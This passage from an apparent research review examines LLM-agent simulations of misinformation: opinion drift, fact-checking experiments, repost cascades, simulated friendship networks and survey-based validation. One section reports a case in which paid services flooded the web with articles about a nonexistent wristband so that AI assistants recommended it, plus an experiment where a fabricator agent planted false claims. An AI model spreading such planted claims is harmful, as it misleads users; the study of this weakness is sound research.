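Later work still finds that agents' opinions shift towards the underlying model's bias. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical model to separate the influences on agents in discussion. In most of the language models tested, the largest influence was a bias on the topic that largely matched the model's answer when prompted alone. The second largest was what the other agent said. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, the group's support for the correct answer moved outside the range of the starting opinions. Averaging cannot produce this result, because if every agent starts between 0.2 and 0.6, any weighted average of their opinions also falls in that range. Something other than the agents' opinions must therefore be influencing the group.

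How much agents' opinions converge depends heavily on the model. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds and surveyed them after each round. They repeated this five times with each of six models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell from 0.47 before discussion to 0.08 after it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5.

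The researchers also surveyed agents that had no discussion. With Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it, so a researcher who had run only the discussion would have credited it with a consensus that formed anyway. With GPT-4.1, the agents moved further apart when left alone (0.60) and closer together when they talked (0.34). In another test, the researchers gave the agents personas firmly committed to one side. Every agent kept to its side when left alone, but 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents had switched sides by the end of a discussion.

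Subsidies are a policy question with no correct answer, so this experiment does not test the drift towards accuracy. But its results mean we cannot assume that other models behave as GPT-3.5 did in 2023.

### How claims gain belief and lose detail

*From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024) was an early attempt to simulate individuals' attitudes to fake news, whereas older models had mostly forecast its overall popularity. Its agents have personalities and memories, exchange opinions at random each day, and reflect on what they have heard. The researchers also tested interventions and concluded that early, suitably frequent ones best balanced cost and effect.

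Agents in a simulation like this may hear the same claim many times. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four small models and found that whether repetition alone makes a claim more credible to an agent depends on the model. Each agent scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one post repeated in all five. The agent then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth or, in separate runs, for importance, interest or sentiment. An illusory truth effect should mainly raise the truth ratings, while simple familiarity should raise all four ratings.

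Repetition raised truth ratings in particular with Gemma 3 4B, and raised every rating with Qwen2.5 7B. With Llama 3.1 8B, truth ratings rose slightly while others fell, and with GPT-5 nano, repetition had no effect on truth ratings. A repeated rumour would therefore gain credibility in a population run on Gemma but not in the same population run on GPT-5 nano. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma may be the most realistic of the four for simulating misinformation. A single bias shared with people is weak evidence for that, especially because the feeds were still in the model's input when it rated the statements, whereas people in the usual experiments have to rely on memory.

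Claims also change as people retell them. *The Stepwise Deception* (Liu, Song and colleagues), a later paper from the same group as *From Skepticism to Acceptance*, simulates how true news gradually turns into fake news. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) measures the change at every step. The researchers passed ten short news articles down chains of 30 GPT-4o agents, each of which rewrote the version it received. An "auditor" model wrote ten factual questions about the original article and scored each rewrite by the number of answers it could no longer recover from the text. The researchers averaged the scores along each chain and called an average of up to 1 "factual error", up to 3 a "lie" and anything higher "propaganda".

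In the first experiment, all 30 agents in a chain had the same persona. Pairing 21 personas with ten articles made 210 chains, and 66 of them reached the "propaganda" level. The "young parent" lost the most facts, with an average score of 5.48, while medical experts and investigative journalists stayed below 2. In the worst chains, most of the loss came between the fifth and ninth rewrites. In the second experiment, the researchers mixed the personas at random, and 179 of 210 chains reached the "propaganda" level.

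These labels are too strong for what the auditor measures, which is how many facts have gone missing. An agent that shortens a crime report to a few safety tips for families could score 10 without stating anything false. Some personas also include instructions to slant the text. The left-wing persona, for example, specifies which issues to highlight and how to frame them, so it is unsurprising that original facts are lost.

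The difference between uniform and mixed chains is more informative. A mixed chain of 30 agents will almost always include several that drop facts quickly, and a careful agent later in the chain cannot restore a fact missing from the only version it sees. The same would be true of people retelling a story from memory, but not of people pressing a share button, which passes on the original text unchanged.

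### Three kinds of fact-checking

In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of correcting false news in a simulated social network. Each run began with 50 agents and lasted 40 steps, with at most two new agents joining per step. A tenth of the posts were false stories collected by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists track misinformation, and the rest came from established news outlets. The agents could like, share, comment on or ignore a post.

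The first condition had no fact-checking. In the second, a separate language model served as a third-party fact-checker and removed posts it confidently judged false. In the third, the agents themselves wrote notes on misleading posts and rated each other's notes, much like Community Notes on X. The fourth, a hybrid, used both methods. The researchers ran each condition with three models.

They conclude that fact-checking suppresses misinformation and also increases engagement with factual news. Their counts support the second claim better than the first. Dividing the total shares, likes and comments by the number of posts gives the following averages, with true posts first and false posts second:

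| Model | No fact-checking | Third-party | Community notes | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 / 0.2 | 17.1 / 8.3 | 2.6 / 0.7 | 15.8 / 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.0 / 0.9 | 40.7 / 9.7 | 4.0 / 0 | 43.1 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.1 / 3.5 | 38.3 / 17.5 | 24.7 / 3.0 | 35.4 / 9.4 |

Third-party fact-checking raised engagement with false posts in all three models. With GPT-4o, true posts attracted about three times as much engagement as false ones both without fact-checking and under the hybrid system, so the hybrid did not increase the relative advantage of true news. False posts clearly fared worse only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under community notes and the hybrid. Some of the engagement may be hostile, since a comment that rebuts a false story counts as much as one that praises it. Even so, "suppresses" does not describe most of these results well.

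It is also unclear whether the corrections caused the changes. In the third-party run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fact-checker caught no false posts, yet engagement with true posts rose from 3.0 to 40.7 per post. Liu and colleagues suspect that agents ignore posts when unsure whether the posts are true. If so, the prompt may matter more than the fact-checks, because turning on fact-checking also adds an instruction to watch for false content. The changes may also be partly due to chance, since the counts are reported without margins of error.

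The fact-checker also flagged many true posts. When the agents ran on GPT-4o and the fact-checker could search the web, it caught every false post, but only 22% of the posts it flagged were false. Having it review ten posts per step instead of five raised that share to 51%, and it still caught 90% of the false posts.

Without fact-checking, agents running on all three models engaged less with false news than with true news, whereas studies of human networks have found that false news spreads faster. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Agents may ignore content when the model has low confidence in it, and developers train commercial models to avoid circulating harmful or doubtful material. Either would make the simulation a poor test of corrections. The DeepSeek-V3 agents, for instance, shared no false posts in any condition, so a fact-check could not have reduced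 their sharing.

### Claims that outlive their source

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, found that agents readily accepted claims about things that do not exist. The researchers compare this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. Each of the study's 540 claims places an invented thing in a category. A claim might, for example, place a nonexistent wristband in a range of fitness trackers.

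The main experiments used groups of six agents. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five had no instructions for or against it. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbours' messages, consulted its own memory and then accepted the claim, rejected it or remained uncertain. Every round, the fabricator and any other agent that accepted the claim each published a supporting article that later searches could find.

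When asked about the claims directly, without messages or articles, none of the ten models accepted more than 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the acceptance rate among the five ordinary agents was 35% with Claude Sonnet 5, 50% with GPT-5.5 and 94.5% with Qwen3-32B, averaged over three network layouts. The layout made little difference to the final rate for most models. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool, and among the three smallest Qwen3 models, acceptance rose with size.

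These results look like the reverse of what Chuang and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different kinds of claims. GPT-3.5 had learned about global warming in training and could return to that knowledge whatever the other agents said. No model had learned anything about Yu and colleagues' invented things, and no page on the simulated web mentioned them before the fabricator began. An agent that searched for the claim would find supporting articles and general background on the topic, but no independent mention of the invented thing. People who look up an unfamiliar product are in a similar position, and many would probably believe what they found. The lack of independent information is a weaker explanation for the claims that the researchers classed as impossible, which the Qwen models still accepted 82% of the time, compared with 98% for the most plausible claims.

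The drift towards accuracy is therefore better understood as a drift towards the model's default answers. The same model may make people look too resistant to misinformation when the simulation uses a well-known conspiracy theory, and too gullible when it uses a newly invented rumour.

To test whether agents would keep accepting a false claim without its source, the researchers removed the fabricator after the fifth round. Its articles stayed online, and the agents kept their memories. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by at most 0.8 percentage points in both models tested (Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B), at every level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points. This persistence is not the continued influence effect, because nobody had corrected the claim.

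Yu and colleagues then tested four defences, apparently with Qwen3-8B. Two were in place from the start and two began in the sixth round, after the fabricator had left:

| Defence | Start | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | Round 1 | 79.7% |
| "Official" label on the original web pages | Round 1 | 83.4% |
| Refutation articles added to the web | Round 6 | 57.1% |
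| Correction sent to every ordinary agent | Round 6 | 27.8% |

The late defences may have worked better because they addressed the specific claim, while the early ones were general. The comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. A warning about the specific claim before the agents first saw it might have worked better than any of the four defences. The results therefore do not contradict the case for early intervention in *From Skepticism to Acceptance*, or Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that late corrections work less well on people.

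A difference in reach may explain much of the gap between the two late defences. Every agent received the direct correction, but a refutation article could influence only agents whose search returned it, and each search showed three results.

### Errors that return as sources

A false claim can also survive in articles that do not endorse it. *When Generated Information Returns* (Yi Liu, 2026) studied this with four models that wrote short news articles about 12 facts, each paired with a false alternative. Two writers worked on each fact over five rounds. Each writer received 12 source items, six of which repeated the false account and two of which gave the correct one. From the third round, writers in one condition also received the two articles from the previous round, while writers in the other received fresh outside material instead. Comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of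 feeding generated articles back to the writers.

In the final round, 92 of the 96 articles in the feedback condition contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the other condition. But only 14 endorsed it, compared with 22. Feeding articles back made the false claim more common and the writing more cautious. If a NASA briefing took place in Washington, for example, a writer might report that many posts place it in Houston. The next writer could then repeat the error from that report, even though the first writer didn't endorse it.

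The increase in articles containing the false claim is small, and six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi K2.6. Endorsement fell overall, but DeepSeek's writers endorsed the claim in six articles in the feedback condition, up from three. When a second language model classified the same articles, the overall pattern was the same. With feedback, 84 articles contained the claim, compared with 79 without it, and 9 endorsed the claim, compared with 19.

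Yi Liu then edited the earlier articles to remove the false detail, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". This made almost no difference. The next articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it in 36 of 48 cases after the edit, compared with 35 of 48 before, and in a second sample the figure was 36 in both conditions. The writers could still find the detail in most of their other source material, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether editing old articles would help once other sources stopped repeating the claim.

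The difference between repeating a claim and endorsing it is a problem for measuring belief in a simulation. From the same text, a researcher who counted endorsements would report that the misinformation was fading, while one who counted articles containing the claim would report that it was spreading.

### When the belief is a setting

In some simulations, how far a belief moves depends largely on settings that the researchers chose. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulated social platform for studying coordinated influence campaigns and ran it with up to 100,000 simulated civilians. Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. The civilians are LLM agents that read and write posts, but they do not report this number. A language model acting as a judge scores each post a civilian sees, and a formula then changes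 the civilian's number by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is how easily that civilian changes, and r is a weight that shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again. λ is the general rate of change for the attitude, d is the direction of the post, and γ is the judge's confidence.

Suppose a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the civilian's trust in its source is 0.6, the judge's confidence is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, with the other terms equal to 1. The civilian's attitude moves by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024. If the researchers had set λ at 0.2, it would have moved by 0.048, and the campaign would appear twice as effective even though the post and the reader were the same.

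Olejnik and colleagues measured a campaign's effect by running the same population with and without it and comparing how much attitudes changed. In 13 such pairs of runs, each with 10,000 civilians, a campaign against public institutions lowered trust by 0.336 points relative to the runs without it. Two other attitudes each moved about 0.13 points in the intended direction. All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

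The significance test shows that random variation between runs of this simulator would be very unlikely to produce the difference. With a different λ, the effect would change roughly in proportion, while the p-value would stay about the same. The test does not show whether people would respond in the same way, because the comparison used no human data. Simulating a larger population would not change that, and the run with 100,000 civilians tested only whether the system could operate at that size. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

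The matched runs are still good practice because they separate the campaign's effect from what the simulated population would have done anyway. The no-discussion control served the same purpose for Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues.

### What a simulation can establish by itself

A simulation can work out the consequences of a set of assumptions. For example, if each person in a chain sees only the latest version of a story, and some of them drop details, the losses will build up however careful the others are. This holds for any population that meets those conditions. Researchers can run the simulation to find out how quickly the losses build up under particular settings, but they need other evidence to tell whether a human population meets the conditions.

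Simulations can also be an easy way to come up with ideas to test on people, though the ideas may turn out to be wrong. Yi Liu's results raise the possibility that cautious reporting keeps false details in circulation. Researchers could test this by giving journalists the same source material and counting how often the false detail appears in their articles. In MOSAIC, engagement oddly rose even though the fact-checker caught nothing. To follow this up, researchers could tell half the users of a real platform that it checks facts and see whether they engage more with true news.

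When the population being studied is AI agents, a simulation gives direct evidence because its results don't depend on agents resembling people. Yu and colleagues cite a case from China in 2026 in which paid services filled the web with articles about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it to users. Their experiment tests the same weakness under controlled conditions. Its results may not carry over exactly to assistants that search the real web, which has far more pages than the simulated one.

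If a health agency used these simulations to decide how to correct a rumour, it would be relying on the simulated users to behave like its citizens. Running more models may only make the lack of evidence for that more obvious. Under MOSAIC's hybrid fact-checking, engagement with false posts fell by about two thirds with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than doubled with DeepSeek-V3 and rose about twentyfold with GPT-4o. Only data from real users could show which of the three, if any, behaves like a human population.

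## Comparisons with real social media activity

Social media platforms record who posted what, when, and who shared it. These records are the most plentiful human data for benchmarking a simulated population, and researchers have used them to check how far simulated posts spread and how simulated users connect.

### Measuring a cascade

A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from a single post. For example, say Marta's sister posts the onion claim at nine in the morning, and Marta, a cousin and a neighbour repost it. Two of the neighbour's followers repost it from him, and a friend of one of those followers reposts it again. The cascade's size, the number of people involved, is seven. Its depth, the length of the longest chain of reposts, is three (neighbour, follower, friend). Its maximum breadth, the largest number of people at the same distance from the original post, is also three.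 Researchers also track these numbers over time, because a cascade that reaches seven people in an hour leaves less time for a correction than one that takes a week.

If all six people had reposted directly from the sister, the size would still be seven, but the depth would be one and the maximum breadth six. A correction sent to the sister's followers would reach everyone in that cascade, but in the original cascade it could miss the three people who got the claim through the neighbour.

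### Real and simulated Twitter cascades

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated cascades with 198 real ones from Twitter (now X). The posts came from two datasets built for rumour detection, and each cascade involved 100 to 700 users. The researchers set up the agents using the real users' profiles, follow links and some earlier posts. A recommendation system selected posts for each agent, and a small language model, Llama 3 8B, chose whether the agent would like, repost, follow or do nothing. Each simulation covered the first 150 minutes of a cascade.

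The researchers measured the error in size, depth and maximum breadth with the formula

error = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (simᵢ − realᵢ)²] / realₙ

where simᵢ and realᵢ are the simulated and real values at minute i, and realₙ is the real value at the end. If a real cascade had reached 20, 60 and 100 people at three moments and the simulation gave 40, 90 and 135, the error would be 29%. The average error in the study was around 30%.

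On average, the simulated cascades had about the right size and maximum breadth but were clearly too shallow. The researchers suggest that their recommendation system reproduced broadcasts by accounts with large followings but was less precise about the intermediaries who pass a post along. Intermediaries matter for misinformation because they can spread a claim to people who will never see a correction sent to the original audience. The averages for size and breadth are also closer to the real values than the individual simulations are, since an overestimate for one post can cancel an underestimate for another.

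The simulation fit the real cascades partly because the researchers supplied real activity data. Each agent's chance of being activated depended on how often the real user had posted at that hour. When the researchers instead made every agent active at every step, in a test on 28 of the cascades, the simulation no longer followed the real ones well. Without the recommendation system, most cascades died out early. The 30% error therefore measures the performance of the whole system. Judging the language model's contribution would require a comparison with a simple epidemic model that uses the same activity data.

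The agents also represented people who had taken part in the real cascades, so the comparison cannot show whether agents would distinguish users who share a rumour from users who scroll past it. Averages over all 198 posts do not show whether agents pass on false claims as often as people do.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked at false claims separately, in a simulation with a million agents. They wrote four false stories that resembled four true ones and had the same popular account post both versions. On every topic, more of the agents' own posts resembled the false story than the true one. This is closer to the pattern in human networks than MOSAIC's results were. But the experiment included only four pairs of stories, and they matched posts to stories by shared vocabulary, so a post debunking a story could count towards that story's influence.

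They also repeated an experiment in which other researchers had randomly given new online comments a first like or dislike. After a first like, simulated Reddit users gave the comments scores close to those people had given. After a first dislike, the agents tended to add more dislikes or fewer likes, while people tended to push the score back up. A simulation might therefore show a rumour fading after an early hostile reaction when it could survive among people.

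When the population grew from 100 agents to 10,000, agents began to herd after a dislike on plainly false posts, such as one placing the Battle of France in Seattle. The researchers take this as evidence that scale matters, but the larger simulation also contained 100 times as many posts, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

### Attitudes over time

Other researchers compare simulated changes in attitudes with those during a real event. An early example is *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024), which recreated social movements on a simulated version of Twitter with several hundred agents. To reduce computation, the simulation combined LLM agents with simpler rule-based ones. The researchers compared the simulation with real data on the average attitude, the variation in attitudes and the shape of the attitude curve over time.

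These measures can give conflicting results. If the real average attitude rises from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.5 over three days and the simulated one rises from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.9, the two curves correlate perfectly even though the simulation is off by 0.4 every day. Mou, Wei and Huang also used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of a curve in time before comparing it with another. A simulated curve with the right shape can score well even if it peaks two days late. But a health agency using the simulation to decide whether and when to publish a correction would need both the attitude level and the timing to be accurate.

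The high correlations that Yao and colleagues reported for Weibo have the same limitation, since a constant gap between the simulated and real curves doesn't lower a correlation. Curves based on posts also leave out people who read without posting, whose attitudes may differ.

### Who connects to whom

A claim can spread only along existing links, so researchers also check whether simulated networks resemble real ones. One common measure is clustering, the extent to which a person's friends are friends with each other. If Marta has four friends, there are six possible pairs among them, and if three of those pairs are friends, her clustering coefficient is 0.5. Another is homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people. A simple measure of political homophily is the share of links that cross party lines divided by the share expected by chance. If half of all links would cross by chance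 but only a quarter do, the ratio is 0.5. A lower ratio means stronger homophily.

Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, asked six language models to create friendships among 50 personas with the demographics of the US population. The most realistic method had the model play one persona at a time and choose friends from a list that also showed the friendships formed so far. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this method produced networks that resembled eight real friendship networks in density, clustering and the presence of a few very popular people. The real networks came from groups such as students, physicians and prisoners. The generated networks matched them better overall than networks from classical formulas did, even when the researchers fitted the formulas to the real data. But the generated networks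 varied less from one another than the real ones did.

The political links were much less realistic. Friendships across party lines were 66% rarer than expected by chance, compared with 47% in an earlier study of Twitter. The true gap between the simulation and real networks may be larger, because the Twitter study covered people who follow politicians and may be unusually partisan. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no friendships crossed party lines, and the network split in two.

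When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its choices, it mentioned politics for 87% of friendships and religion, the next most common reason, for 43%. These explanations may not reflect how the model chose, but political homophily remained the strongest kind even when the researchers shuffled the personas' traits. Letting the model add interests to the personas didn't help, because the interests were political stereotypes. The model listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

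In a misinformation simulation built on such a network, partisan rumours and corrections would rarely cross from one side to the other. The polarisation could come entirely from how the model selected friends. A researcher can avoid this by using a real network, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues did for their cascades, but only if the agents do not change it by following and unfollowing each other.

### Six interventions on a simulated platform

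Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, let the agents build the network themselves. They gave 500 agents personas from a US election survey and let them post about news, repost and follow each other for 10,000 steps. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and the rest came from strangers, with heavily reposted posts more likely to appear. The researchers ran the simulation five times with GPT-4o-mini.

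The platform developed three familiar problems. The agents formed partisan communities, with an average of 92% of links staying within a group. This corresponds to an E–I index (links between groups minus links within them, divided by all links) of −0.84. Followers were also distributed very unequally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83, where 0 means everyone has the same number of followers and values approach 1 when one user has them all. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was close to zero in one run.

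Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed for real platforms. The follower counts below are averages over five runs:

| Change to the platform | Followers of the most-followed agent | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Much less inequality, but more attention to partisan users |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
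| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | More links across parties and less attention to partisan users, but slightly more inequality |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | More following and reposting, but little change in structure |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

The researchers conclude that the three problems may come from the basic design of social media, since they arose without a recommendation algorithm. But a feed that favours heavily reposted posts from strangers already uses a simple recommendation algorithm. Replacing it with a chronological selection reduced the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, which suggests that the algorithm caused much of the inequality in followers. Partisan sorting persisted after that change, but the results of Chang and colleagues suggest that it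 could reflect the model's exaggerated preference for political allies.

This preference could also make the interventions look weaker than they are. Larooij and Törnberg made their changes more extreme than a real company would accept and describe the results as upper bounds on the real effects. This holds only if people respond no more strongly than the agents do. If people are more willing than agents to follow someone from the other party, showing them more posts from that party could do more good on a real platform than in the simulation.

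### Individuals and groups together

Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, evaluated agents at both the individual and the collective level. They first compared political personas with data from people and found that the agents reproduced the broad differences between parties, but members of the same party were too alike and sometimes stereotypical. They then gave agents different personalities and ran 1,080 structured dialogues to see which rhetorical strategies persuaded them. The overall patterns matched theoretical predictions, but the agents changed their beliefs more than people do.

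Too little variety in agents' beliefs can alter a cascade even when the average belief is right. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, the average belief in a rumour is 0.5, and only people above 0.8 share it unprompted. If beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 670 people will share the rumour unprompted. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 13 will. Agents that are too alike could give a rumour too few early sharers, while agents that are too easy to persuade could make it spread too readily after that. The two errors might cancel out and produce a cascade of the right size.

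### Why a matching pattern is weak evidence

Different individual rules can produce the same collective pattern, a problem familiar from the older opinion models. Errors that cancel are one case of it. Suppose 100 people see the onion claim and 30 share it. Perhaps 30 people believe the claim and share it for that reason. Or perhaps nobody believes it, but 60 people are not thinking about accuracy and half of them share the post because they find it amusing. If the same 30 people share at the same times, the two cascades will have identical size, depth, breadth and timing. But a fact-check that halves belief would halve sharing in the first population and might do nothing in the second, where a reminder to think about accuracy would work better.

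Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. Matching more patterns at once helps narrow down the possible mechanisms, because fewer rules will fit them all. In *OASIS*, for instance, the simulated cascades were too shallow, which their average size did not show.

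A match is also less impressive if the researchers tuned the simulation to produce it, as Yao and colleagues did for Weibo, because most designs have enough settings to fit many curves. A fairer test would tune the settings on one event and then use them unchanged to predict another.

Finally, the model's training data may include descriptions of the event or pattern being simulated. Llama 3 appeared years after the rumours that Yang, Zhang and colleagues used. It is unlikely to have memorised how many people reposted each one by a given minute, but it may well have learned which ones were false. Mou, Wei and Huang changed users' names for privacy, but a model could still recognise a famous movement from its posts. Larooij and Törnberg point out that training data also includes social science. An agent that joins an echo chamber may be reproducing published descriptions of echo chambers,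 and testing it on a recent event would not rule this out.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how 35 studies had validated simulations with interacting LLM agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and some researchers asked another language model to make that judgement. Most of the studies reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg propose that a test should address the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to explain, use human data and cover several runs. By this standard, human-sounding posts do little to support a claim about how rumours spread. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which recreates a technology forum from the social media site Voat, likewise warns that realistic conversations do not guarantee a realistic platform.

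The review covers work found by March 2025, and roughly half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes the methods for validating such simulations as nascent.

### Simulations as tools for exploring mechanisms

Larooij and Törnberg defend their own platform on different grounds. They aimed to build the simplest environment that reproduces well-known problems, so that they could explore what might cause them, and did not try to match real data closely. They propose that reposts introduce users to new accounts, which some users then follow. Emotional and partisan reposting would therefore shape the network, which would in turn shape what people see and repost. They present this as a starting point for further research.

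Such models have a long history. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from the early 1970s, showed how individual choices about neighbours can produce a divided city. It leaves out most of what causes segregation in real cities, but its rules are so simple that it is easy to change one and see why the outcome changes.

In their review, however, Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that simulations with language models lack this simplicity, because nobody can trace why an agent makes a particular choice. They suggest these simulations may be most useful early in research, for trying out ideas quickly.

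This defence seems reasonable for the repost mechanism. Researchers could examine the mechanism further by replacing the language model with a simple rule for reposting and following. If the partisan communities still formed, the mechanism would not depend on a particular model's quirks. Otherwise, researchers could look for the cause in how the model chooses whom to follow.

A more ambitious use of simulations is to screen interventions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares several candidates in a simulation before testing on people, because human trials are slow and expensive. The simulation needs to rank the interventions correctly, even if it gets the size of their effects wrong. Matching a past cascade or a friendship network doesn't show that it can do this, because neither comparison tests how people respond when the platform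 changes.

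## Comparisons with surveys of who believes and shares false claims

In a survey, researchers can ask the same person whether they believe a claim, whether they would share it and who they talk to, whereas platform records show only what people did with it. Researchers can write that person's answers into a persona, ask an LLM agent with that persona about the same claims and compare its replies with the person's. This tests whether the simulation makes the right people susceptible to false claims, which can't be determined from the size of a cascade.

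### One agent for each respondent

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) ran this test on three online surveys. In 2023, 486 Americans judged five false health claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. In 2025, 377 Americans judged three misleading climate memes. In 2020, 708 South Koreans judged five political claims about the pandemic, including one that buying masks at a pharmacy would leak personal data for use in election fraud.

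The respondents had also named the people they talk to, given details such as each person's age or political leaning, and said how well those people knew one another. Misinformation surveys often leave out such personal networks, and few earlier simulations of susceptibility had included them.

The researchers created one agent per respondent. The prompt gave the country and date of the survey and told the model to adopt the participant's demographics, attitudes, behaviours and network, and to answer "based ONLY on the profile". Profiles from the health survey included the participant's age and income, how much they trusted scientists, how often they got health news from social media, and the people they discussed health with. For that survey, the model rated the accuracy of one claim from 1 to 7. A separate prompt with the same profile asked how willing the participant would be to share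 the claim with friends or family, on the same scale. The climate survey used yes-or-no questions, and the Korean survey used a four-point scale for accuracy and a three-point scale for sharing.

Choi and colleagues put these questions to 13 configurations of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and the Allen Institute for AI. Some configurations reasoned step by step before answering. They also tried two other versions of the prompt, one that moved the description of the network from the beginning of the profile to the end and one that replaced detailed answers with summary scores.

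### Plausible totals, weak individual matches

The researchers compared the overall spread of simulated and human answers using measures such as the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move to match the human distribution. Suppose half of the respondents rate a claim 1, half rate it 3, and every agent rates it 2. The averages are identical, but each agent's answer has to move by one point. For belief in the health claims, the distance ranged from about 5% of the scale with the best configuration to 18% with the worst. No model or prompt was consistently best across the surveys.

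The researchers used a rank correlation to check whether the agents' order of susceptibility matched that of the people they represented. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With the answers averaged over all 13 configurations, the correlation for belief was between .24 and .32 in the three surveys. For sharing, it was .28 for the health claims, .15 for the climate memes and .02 for the Korean claims, so in the Korean survey the simulation gave almost no information about who would share a false claim.

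### Belief and sharing become nearly the same thing

The agents also tied sharing to belief much more closely than people did. These are the rank correlations between the two under the original prompt:

| | Health | Climate | Korean politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .606 | .418 | .342 |
| Agents | .925 | .956 | .749 |

The other prompts gave similar results. People's beliefs are a fairly poor guide to what they share. On average, 50% of the American respondents agreed with a climate meme, but only 23% said they were likely to share one. The Bluetooth claim showed the reverse, with average ratings of 1.33 for accuracy and 1.57 for willingness to share. The same people answered both questions in these surveys, unlike in the COVID-19 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, so the results show directly that many individuals' beliefs and sharing intentions differ.

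The agents' belief and sharing ratings were consistent even though the researchers asked for them in separate prompts, so a model could not base its sharing rating on its earlier accuracy rating. Both ratings probably came from the same interpretation of the profile, in which a person who distrusts scientists, for example, both believes and shares false claims.

Because these agents' sharing closely tracks their belief, a simulation of spread would overstate the effect of corrections. A fact-check that lowered belief would lower sharing by almost as much. The simulation would also be a poor test of accuracy reminders, which work by making people less likely to share claims they don't believe, because these agents rarely share such claims in the first place.

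### When a profile explains too much

Choi and colleagues next asked how much of the variation in people's answers their profiles could explain. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a person's actual answer, ŷᵢ is the answer predicted from the profile and ȳ is the average answer. If three people answer 1, 3 and 5 and the predictions are 2, 3 and 4, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so R² is 0.75. The predictions came from an elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks the weight of features that add little. The researchers fitted it on four fifths of the respondents at a time and tested it on the rest. They then did the same with the agents' answers.

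The table gives the results for the original prompt. The third column of figures is the correlation described above between agents and people. The last column is the square root of the human R², which is roughly the correlation between the regression's predictions and people's answers.

| Survey and outcome | R², people | R², agents | Agents' correlation with people | Regression's correlation with people |
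|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, belief | .069 | .831 | .24 | .26 |
| Health, sharing | .191 | .862 | .28 | .44 |
| Climate, belief | .102 | .759 | .29 | .32 |
| Climate, sharing | .205 | .752 | .15 | .45 |
| Korean politics, belief | .228 | .740 | .32 | .48 |
| Korean politics, sharing | .042 | .580 | .02 | .20 |

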